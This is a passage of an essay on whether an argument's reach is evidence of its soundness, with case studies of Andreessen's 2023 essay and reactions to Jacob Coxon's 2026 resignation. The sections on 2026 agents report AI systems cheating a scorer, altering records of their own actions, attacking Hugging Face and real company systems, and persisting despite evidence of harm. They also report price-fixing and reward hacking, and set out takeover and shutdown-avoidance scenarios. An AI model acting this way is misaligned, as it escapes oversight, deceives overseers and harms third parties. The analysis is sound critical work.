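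Dedrick would presume that a crowd is competent unless the question gives a reason to doubt it. One such question is whether intelligent aliens exist. In a survey of 26,492 people in 24 countries, 61 percent said they believed in alien civilizations. If those people met Condorcet's conditions, a majority that large would make it almost certain that alien civilizations exist. But hardly anyone has evidence about this, so there is no reason to think the public does better than a coin toss. For most people, the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction is more like the one about aliens than the one about fish. This is a problem for anyone who cites a large audience as evidence that the danger is real or that it is imaginary.

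### When believers copy one another

Suppose 101 judges would each be right 60 percent of the time alone, but 100 of them copy the remaining judge's vote. The majority is then right 60 percent of the time, as often as the judge they copied.

Much less copying can do nearly as much damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability *f*, and otherwise votes independently with probability *p* of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy and they judge correctly, which has probability (1 − *f*) × *p*. A huge crowd can reliably overrule a mistaken leader only if this is more than one half, so *f* must be less than 1 − 1/(2*p*).

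For voters who are right 60 percent of the time on their own, the limit is about a 17 percent chance of copying the leader. If each has a 20 percent chance of copying, they are right only 48 percent of the time when the leader is wrong, so a huge crowd will almost always repeat the leader's mistake. Even with only 101 voters, including a leader who is no more accurate than the rest, the majority is right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if nobody copies.

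People who never speak to each other can also make the same mistakes. Jurors may vote by secret ballot, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, most of them will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no crowd, however large, can be more reliable than the facts and evidence its members share. If that evidence misleads them on one question in five, the majority will get about one in five wrong, no matter how many people vote. Similarly, readers who all learned about an AI incident from the same news report can all be misled by its errors.

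In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson should conclude when more experts support one side of a dispute than the other. He answered with Bayes' rule, treating an expert's belief as evidence. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a number called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an expert would believe a claim 60 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, so the expert's belief raises even odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent. If a second expert independently comes to believe the claim, the odds multiply by 1.5 again and the probability rises to about 69 percent. With ten such experts, it reaches about 98 percent.

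Suppose instead that the other nine are followers of the first, as in Goldman's example of a guru with slavish disciples. A disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio for each disciple is 1, and the probability stays at 60 percent. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things, but even ten thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

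A second believer adds evidence for an argument if that person might have caught the first believer's mistake. According to Goldman, that could happen because the second person has separate evidence, such as a different experiment, or has looked hard for flaws in the first person's reasoning and found none. Twenty engineers who tried and failed to find a flaw in an argument are therefore better evidence for it than a million people who heard it and liked it.

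Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless as extra evidence. This objection seems strongest when a newcomer doesn't know how good the leader is. A large following suggests that the leader's past forecasts were good if people checked them before deciding whom to follow. If people came for startup advice, it suggests that the advice was good, or at least entertaining, and reveals little about the leader's judgment of AI.

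### Why views do not work as votes

Condorcet's theorem requires a count of the votes on each side, and view counts don't show whether viewers agree. A like is closer to a vote, but if a million people see a post and 10,000 like it, we don't know whether the other 990,000 agree.

An essay's audience also isn't voting on a single question. Dedrick discusses an advertisement for the best-selling minivan in America and finds that its main fault is not the appeal to popularity. Buyers chose among many vans for many reasons, so the sales figures don't answer any one question with two possible answers. An essay that calls AI safety concerns a cult, a sales pitch and a repeat of old scares makes at least three claims, and the number of likes doesn't show which of them readers accepted.

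Independence fails even more clearly, because views produce more views. Social media recommendation systems choose what each user sees next, largely by predicting what the user will react to. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Angry replies counted too, so a post that started a fight could spread much further than one that readers quietly accepted. Each new round of replies could then bring the post to more people. A million views may therefore reflect the reactions of a few thousand early readers, amplified by a program that was not designed to check whether the argument is sound.

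Fame has a similar effect. If 5 percent of an author's followers see each post, an investor with two million followers starts with an audience of 100,000, while a researcher with 2,000 followers starts with 100. The investor's initial audience is a thousand times larger regardless of what either post says.

### Testing whether virality means anything

Reach could still be evidence of soundness if sound arguments spread more often despite all this. Perhaps knowledgeable readers recommend them, or critics stop unsound ones from spreading. One way to check is to apply the likelihood ratio to popularity, as *A normative framework for argument quality* (Hahn and Hornikx, 2016) does for popular opinion. Under this rule, evidence is useless if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Crowds of people with cameras are a sign that London attracts tourists, but cars with four wheels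 are not, because London would have those even without tourists.

For a viral essay, the ratio is the share of sound essays that go viral divided by the share of unsound ones that do. If 4 percent of 500 sound essays and 6 percent of 500 unsound ones go viral, then 20 of the viral essays are sound and 30 are unsound. A reader who knows nothing else about an essay from this group should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is sound from 50 percent to 40 percent once it goes viral.

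The result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Swapping them would raise the chance of soundness to 60 percent, and equal rates would leave it at 50. If viral hits were a hundred times rarer, at 4 and 6 in every 10,000, the answer would still be 40 percent, so the rarity of viral essays is no reason to believe one. If an author is so famous that everything they write goes viral, the ratio is 1, and the size of the audience is not evidence of soundness.

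Researchers have to measure the real rates, because nobody can work them out from first principles. Unsound essays may have an advantage because their writers can make the story simpler or more shocking than the facts allow, but sound ones may last longer because they survive criticism. Which effect is larger could differ between a podcast audience and the readers of a technical journal.

Even where reach is informative, a reader who has carefully checked an essay's premises and reasoning learns little more from its view count. Hahn and Hornikx make a similar point about credentials. They note that a degree is a sign of expertise, but learning about it adds nothing once we have established that someone is an expert. Readers make mistakes when they check, so the verdicts of other competent people remain useful, but a view count does not include them.

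The same test applies to people who raise the alarm. The number of views on Coxon's resignation post is no better as evidence than the number of views on a post that mocks it. The letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 is better evidence, because each of them endorsed a particular text and many had relevant experience. Their signatures are stronger evidence than one person's opinion but weaker than 1,100 independent opinions would be, because the signers work for a few companies, read much of the same research and talk to one another. The list of signatures also leaves out colleagues who read the letter and declined to sign.

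### Small audiences

A small audience is hardly evidence of whether an argument is sound, though writers with few readers sometimes console themselves that the public ignores anything deep. In the example of 1,000 essays, unsound work spreads more easily, but almost all the essays fail to go viral, including 480 of the 500 sound ones and 470 of the 500 unsound ones. An essay that fails to go viral therefore has about a 50.5 percent chance of being sound, compared with 50 percent for the essays as a whole. A careful report on how to test AI systems may have 300 readers, but so may an unsound essay claiming to prove that AI systems are already conscious and plotting.

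### What reach is good evidence of

A large audience is much better evidence about the public than about the argument. If hardly anyone were interested in AI, a post about a resignation from an AI company would be unlikely to reach so many people. Although recommendation systems can show people subjects they never asked for, a large audience is still clearly evidence of public interest. It also shows that the author can hold people's attention.

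An argument's reach can also help predict its political effects. Politicians pay attention to what voters are talking about, and an argument that millions of people have heard is more likely to turn up in letters to Congress and campaign speeches than one only specialists know. An official or researcher may therefore sensibly spend a week answering a viral essay that seems plainly wrong, even if they could safely ignore the same mistakes in an essay with ten readers.

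## Case study: Marc Andreessen's essay of 2023

Andreessen's viral 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, is still the best-known statement of the charge that AI safety concerns are a panic. Andreessen makes five points against the fear of extinction. He says that AI is mathematics and code that people own; that it is not alive, so it has no goals; that the fear is an old myth; that nobody can test the prediction; and that the people who believe it have joined a cult or earn their living from it. The point about goals matters most, because if AI cannot pursue goals, it cannot pursue one that conflicts with ours.

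### The author and how the essay spread

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser that became the foundation of his company Netscape. He is now a general partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow, so it gains from an AI boom and could lose from strict rules. Andreessen is open about this interest. He ends the essay by calling AI engineers heroes and saying his firm is "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". The podcaster Harry Stebbings later said that the firm manages more than $90 billion, according to a transcript by Versolexis, though much of that money is in other technologies.

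The essay came out on a16z's website on June 6, 2023, and also ran in The Free Press, an online newspaper. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, covered the nearly 7,000-word "manifesto" for *Fortune* the same day. In *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen’s Why AI Will Save the World*, a worried poster on a forum for effective altruists asked for rebuttals because the essay was gaining readers fast, helped by Andreessen's 1.2 million Twitter followers.

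Andreessen had a political reason for writing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded later that month, he complained that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and said he couldn't let the demands for new laws go unanswered.

The essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill us, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four and accepts the last. Misuse is one of the main AI safety concerns, so he shares part of the worry that he calls a panic. He recommends enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense, and he adds that the greatest risk is that China will dominate the technology.

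### Mathematics and code

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, like asking how much the number seven weighs. He writes that AI is mathematics, code and computers, and that people build, own, use and control it.

All of this is true except perhaps the last part, which is the point in dispute. Knowing what something is made of is rarely enough to predict how it will behave. A guided missile, for example, is also hardware and code that people own, but it can still hit the wrong airplane.

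Andreessen told Stratechery that an AI system "has what we design into it". That fairly describes tax software, where programmers write each rule. The engineers who make a language model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and nobody fully understands them. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, as its designers intended, the boat circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did.

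Andreessen also makes two claims that don't fit together. He writes that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will, but elsewhere he predicts that it will be "the control layer for everything in the world". People can ignore most faults in toasters, but a fault in a system that controls everything would be serious whether or not the system was alive.

### Does a goal require a living thing?

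The essay's most quoted argument is that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, suggests that the sentence contains an unusual number of questionable assumptions.

The main assumption is that only living things have goals, and whether it is true depends on what a goal is. In one sense, having a goal involves feeling something, as a hungry person longs for dinner. In another sense, a system has a goal if it chooses actions for their results and tries different ones when the first ones fail. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used this second sense when they argued in 1943 that some machines are purposeful, such as a torpedo that seeks its target. A chess program that gives up a knight to save its queen has the goal of winning in the same sense, and its opponent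 has to plan for that, although nobody thinks the program is alive.

If by "want" Andreessen means a feeling, he may well be right that AI wants nothing, but nothing about safety follows from that, because the torpedo can sink a ship without feeling anything. If he means a kind of behavior, the torpedo and the chess program are counterexamples. His argument seems convincing only because the word "want" covers both meanings.

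Andreessen gave Stratechery a better version of this argument. He said that people and animals evolved through billions of years of violent competition, which left them with a drive to fight and dominate. AI systems have no such history, so there is no reason to expect them to have that drive. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to be aggressive like an animal.

The essay does not address the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. AI systems also go through their own selection process, in which reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, sometimes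 including persistence or trickery.

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, discussed the point about evolution with Andreessen in *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023). According to a summary by Summify, Harris argued that general intelligence implies the ability to form goals that nobody foresaw, and that a competent system with the wrong aims could be dangerous without malice. The claim about new goals is speculative, but the claim about competence doesn't depend on it, since people routinely give AI systems goals.

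Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and mostly agrees with Andreessen, asked him about a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, a superintelligent system assigned to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen sees a contradiction in a system clever enough to evade every control yet so stupid that it cares only about paperclips. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant swindler, for example, doesn't swindle out of confusion, and more intelligence would probably make him better at it.

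Thompson then pointed out that Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motives, since he expected machines to be smarter than people but have no will of their own. Andreessen didn't really answer. He likened his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, and argued that existing language models were already "really good at moral reasoning", so a superintelligent one would surely be capable of it too.

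The models are indeed good at reasoning about morality, but that is different from acting on the conclusions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a test of how it would run a business, although the model had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

### What agents did in 2026

In 2023 both sides had to argue about goals mostly from thought experiments. By 2026 there was a long record of AI agents at work, including the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

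OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

According to a shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had a method of producing the right answer to any task within four hours. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had apparently never installed such a check. To make the cheating look legitimate, they tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack, alter the records of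 their own actions and tamper with the scoring. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

This is goal-directed behavior by any ordinary standard. Unlike a toaster, the agents tried another method when one failed, and the projects continued after individual agents had stopped running.

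LeCun's objection, that the agents did what people had asked of them, is partly right. Their aim came from the test, and they had been told to hack. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong added that impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating. But the agents also caused the kind of trouble that the comparison with King Midas describes. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and many wrote that doing so was outside their task before they joined in.

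Anthropic's assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models, also in hacking exercises, gained access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to an honest misunderstanding, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers later tested that explanation by restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the episode, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

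Some evidence also supported Andreessen's side. Another Claude model stopped its attack as soon as it recognized that its target was real, although it kept going in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about what the drop means because the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Still, the drop fits Andreessen's view that engineers find and fix faults as they go.

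### How far this is from extinction

None of these agents was trying to hurt people, let alone kill everyone. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to escape oversight. The OpenAI agents coordinated and falsified records, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

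Cotra was nevertheless alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when she compares it with the cheating known six months earlier. The rest might happen, she writes, if agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruited newer models and weakened the systems meant to catch them. The company would hand over more and more of its work to AI, and eventually governments and armies would depend on the same AI systems.

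Every step after the first few is conjecture, and Cotra's 50 percent is an impression of distance, not a probability. Some readers asked her how the agents would take over, and others suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task. That is a reasonable description of what happened in July, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because such a system might also hide from people if hiding helped.

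Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that any important removal is disclosed in the text. They may therefore have missed things, but the scale of the cooperation is not in doubt.

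### Testable claims

Andreessen reasonably asks the people who predict extinction what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He complains that the usual reply is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but some parts of the argument that AI could cause it can now be tested. One part is that capable systems will pursue a task by means their makers have ruled out, and the incidents of 2026 confirm this. Another is that they will carry on when they have good evidence of real harm, and Anthropic's reruns show that some models sometimes do. A third is that systems will deceive their human overseers persistently and well. That mostly did not happen in the summer of 2026, and the argument would be much stronger if it had. In August 2026 Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably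 be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, so it should be possible to tell by the spring of 2027 whether she was right.

Thompson put the same question to Andreessen, asking what testable hypothesis supported his own position. Andreessen replied by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". By August 2026, the part about seizing control of computers no longer sounded far-fetched. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also compromised the company's own infrastructure, and that this had continued after July 13.

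When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said an AI that began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip factories or hiring someone to murder him. Falsifying the record of one's own actions is fairly devious, but much less serious than murder. His examples would come too late to be of much use as danger signs, because a system able to build chip factories in secret would already be extremely hard to stop.

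Andreessen's own forecasts fail the test he sets. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", but no amount of observation could confirm that it never will.

### Myths and cults

Andreessen traces the fear of AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, to *Frankenstein* and to the *Terminator* films. His October 2023 manifesto lists the same stories. These stories probably make a robot uprising easier to imagine than a slow failure of the power grid, so people shouldn't judge a danger by how vividly they can imagine it. But a story can't make a danger less real, just as the myth of Icarus is no evidence that airplanes are safe. Andreessen partly concedes this when he suggests that such myths evolved to make people take the risks of new technologies seriously.

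He is harsher when he calls believers in AI risk a cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming transformation of society will change everything, and inserts AI terms in square brackets to show how well it fits. He writes that these believers have "whipped themselves into a frenzy" and notes that they had a wealthy donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in 2022.

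This argument has some merit. Many of the people most worried about AI know one another, live near San Francisco and have read the same books, so their opinions are far from independent. But the same method would also discredit Andreessen's own essay, because a hostile reader could use it to fill in every bracket. He expects AI to transform society, predicts a "material utopia" if it replaces all human labor, and calls the engineers building it "heroes, every one". He told Stratechery that he distrusts utopias as much as apocalypses and expects progress to come a step at a time, which is a more careful view than the one in his essay.

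Some of the people who warn about AI helped invent it. Andreessen told Stratechery that they deserve no special trust when they predict how AI will affect society, because great nuclear physicists were "catastrophically bad" at making such predictions about their own work. Ben Thompson, who interviewed him, asked why people should then trust the inventor of a browser. Andreessen agreed that he was only "one voice among many" but said he was not the one predicting doom. However, he was predicting that AI would be the best thing our civilization has ever created, which is also a forecast about society.

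Andreessen also suggests that inventors who confess their work may destroy the world are claiming credit for its importance. He tells readers to "watch their actions, not their words", because people who truly feared AI would not keep building it. That is a serious challenge to executives who warn of extinction while they raise money for larger models. They usually answer that someone less careful would build the systems anyway, which is also a convenient answer for them. But the challenge doesn't apply to Hinton, who had left Google a month before the essay came out so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

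### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains who benefits from the alarm using an idea the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Yandle's example was the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups were more effective together than either would have been alone, because the Baptists supplied a respectable argument and the bootleggers had money at stake.

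Yandle's theory explains why some rules pass and why they take a strange form. In 1977, Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that new coal-fired power plants had to install expensive equipment to remove sulfur, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. The change pleased both environmentalists and the producers of high-sulfur coal, whose product was now at less of a disadvantage. The rule was clumsy, but sulfur pollution did damage people's lungs.

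In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are companies that want licensing rules to keep out smaller rivals. Andreessen cites as a precedent the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest American banks grew even bigger. The warning is reasonable and a good reason to read any AI bill closely. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, as he acknowledges when he writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

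Andreessen then stretches the idea. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and he includes the whole profession of AI safety researchers, who he says are "paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law itself, because it shut down their competitors. A university researcher doesn't sell a rival product. Alarm may help with the next grant, but that is an ordinary conflict of interest, which cancer researchers also have.

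If a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, so is a share in the profits. An investor in AI startups gains when a restrictive bill fails, just as an established company may gain when one passes, and a16z has since helped fund political campaigns against strict rules. Investors also have their own Baptists, such as patients who hope AI will find a cure for their disease. By his own standard, Andreessen is at least as much a bootlegger as the researchers he accuses. Thompson raised this at the start of their interview, saying he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", or promote what they have invested in. Andreessen joked in reply that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow".

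The joke is fair because everyone has interests, but that also means interests can't discredit only one side. Nor do they reliably predict what people will conclude. Point Nine invests in AI companies too, but its reply rejects Andreessen's view of the risk. *Why AI may not save the world*, another critical reply, is by someone who invests in private companies for a living and is "MASSIVELY bullish on AI".

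A commentator's record can be more informative than his motives. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, noted that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. When Thompson asked about this, Andreessen replied that his firm is "a hundred percent on the side of innovation" regardless of the current mood. That is a respectable policy for an investor, but it makes his enthusiasm for AI weak evidence, just like the disapproval of a critic who condemns every new technology.

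Before he turns to the risks, Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. A few paragraphs later he says that he will question motives after all, because his opponents' position is so extreme and unscientific. The passages on motives and cults that follow are longer than his argument that AI has no goals.

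### What Andreessen says now

In 2026 Andreessen was as optimistic as before, though he put more weight on how slowly the world changes. In April, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people are messy and don't all adopt a technology at once. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. In late June he discussed the economy in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He argued there that the biggest economic effects are still to come and that regulation, policy and infrastructure are among the main obstacles.

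The argument about pace is better than the one about toasters because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can want anything. It works well against predictions that AI will eliminate all office jobs within a year or two, but less well against the danger Cotra describes. That danger would begin on an AI company's own computers, where agents don't have to wait for eight billion people to adopt anything. All three conversations took place before the attack on Hugging Face.

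## Case study: the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His warning about AI drew a huge audience. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

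### What Coxon claimed

The thread takes about two minutes to read, but it contains four kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

- Testimony: the people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many executives admit more fear in private than in public.
- Forecast: AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources.
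- Accusation: neither company is acting responsibly. Many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they race anyway because they expect everyone else to behave worse.
- Remedy: American AI companies should agree to slow down, and a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary.

Coxon never explains how AI would kill everyone. He mentions the pace of progress and the attack on Hugging Face, but his main evidence for the danger is that well-placed people believe in it. This is testimony, so its strength depends heavily on whether he is honest and in a position to know. Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals, by contrast, is equally sound or unsound whoever makes it.

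The accusation is milder than it sounds. In an interview with Axios the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He was worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He seems to mean that joining the race is itself irresponsible, not that a safety rule was broken. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

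### What his colleagues and his chief executive said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not "clearly on track" to have one.

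According to Lichtenberg, two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the moment called for "extreme caution".

These replies are more useful than the view count for judging the thread. Hubinger had been publishing on how AI systems might deceive their trainers since 2019, so he did not get his opinion from Coxon. He, Marks and Benton work for the same company, so they are not fully independent witnesses, but their agreement is still strong evidence for the testimony because they were describing their own beliefs and those of their colleagues.

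A few replies on X are much weaker evidence of how common the belief is. "The people building AI" could mean most of them or a worried minority, and employees who thought Coxon was talking nonsense may not have replied.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to pace its progress. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He was blunter in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, where he said of the risks that "for too long the industry lied" and that "we need to slow down".

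Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon suggested a possible ban on improving models and objected to a private company launching the final stage of the race by itself. Amodei writes in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo reads this as leaving Anthropic to decide its own pace while outside evaluators watch, and concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The suspicion was reasonable, but the conclusion came early, only five days after the thread.

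### Why this warning spread

Mills reported the best-sourced figure for the thread's reach, more than 115 million views on September 9, about a day after Coxon posted it. By the morning of September 13, paddo counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views. Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts" on X, but that treats each view as a different person, which is not how X counts views.

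Other people had given nearly the same warning to far fewer readers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million. By September 13, Coxon had drawn about 28 times as many views as Leike and well over a hundred times as many as Sharma. Leike and Sharma had both worked on safety. Coxon, whose job had been to make models more capable, drew the most views despite having the least relevant experience of the three.

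Some of the gap could reflect better evidence. The attack on Hugging Face happened after Leike and Sharma had resigned, and it made the warning easier to believe. But the case for worry is unlikely to have become a hundred times stronger between February and September.

Lichtenberg thinks the public mood explains much of the reaction. Opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity rates. People already angry at AI companies had a reason to share an insider's accusation against them, but worry about electricity rates has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

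paddo credits Coxon's colleagues. Earlier resignations met with silence from the company, but this time senior people confirmed the story in public. If that is why the thread spread, its reach is at least connected to something that counts as evidence. The replies came so quickly that nobody can tell from the totals how much of the audience they brought in, and some colleagues may have replied because the thread was already everywhere.

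Two kinds of cascade may have contributed to the reaction. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not anyone has produced new evidence. In a preference cascade, people who privately held an opinion admit to it once others have. Hubinger's reply looks like the second kind and is some evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed beforehand. A stranger who became frightened after seeing the thread for the tenth time is an example of the first kind and adds no evidence, but a view count doesn't distinguish between the two.

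Some of the publicity was also planned. By paddo's account, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. It is normal to arrange coverage before an announcement.

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the posts gained huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". That is probably not always true, since Sharma got only a million views.

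### Objections to the claim

Gary Marcus was the most careful of the critics who argued that Coxon was wrong about AI. GBH's *Gary Marcus* describes him as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and the founder of two AI companies. He has spent much of his career studying the limits of AI systems and how humans acquire language.

Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people at the two companies believe, because Coxon spent three years there, and he agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris. But Marcus objects to the forecast. He writes that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human being. He has never seen anyone explain it well, and he notes that Coxon has not tried.

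This objection is strong, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Some people live on remote islands, and others would have months to adapt. The usual reply is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But that reply assumes that a conflict between people and machines would resemble chess, where the better thinker nearly always wins. Marcus doubts that it would, and he accuses people who worry about such a conflict of knowing nothing about how wars work. The lack of an explanation of how AI would kill everyone is a good reason to distrust high estimates of extinction by 2030, but Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill us all by then.

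Marcus also blames the alarm for enriching AI companies, saying investors "toss in billions more" whenever they hear it. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of that effect in the figures up to 2024.

In October, Marcus warned on television that AI would lead to loss of life and said companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

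Philip Ball has a doctorate in physics and was an editor at the journal *Nature* for many years. He believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but writes that Hubinger's figure of 10 percent "seems plucked out of thin air". He is right that it came without a calculation, and it is best read as a statement of how worried Hubinger is. People sensibly put rough odds on events that have never happened, such as a war between two particular countries, but they should be able to give reasons for those odds. Ball should give reasons too, since dismissing the danger as a fantasy amounts to giving it very low odds.

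Ball was also unimpressed when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen and Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball says he could have come up with that answer himself without inside knowledge. That is true, and it is a reason not to treat Coxon as a source of secret information. But it also means anyone can check the example, which makes it better evidence than a private conversation at the company.

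Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that before the attack OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a fair correction to headlines about AI that had "gone rogue". It weakens Coxon's forecast, but it gives equal support to his accusation that companies in a race will be careless.

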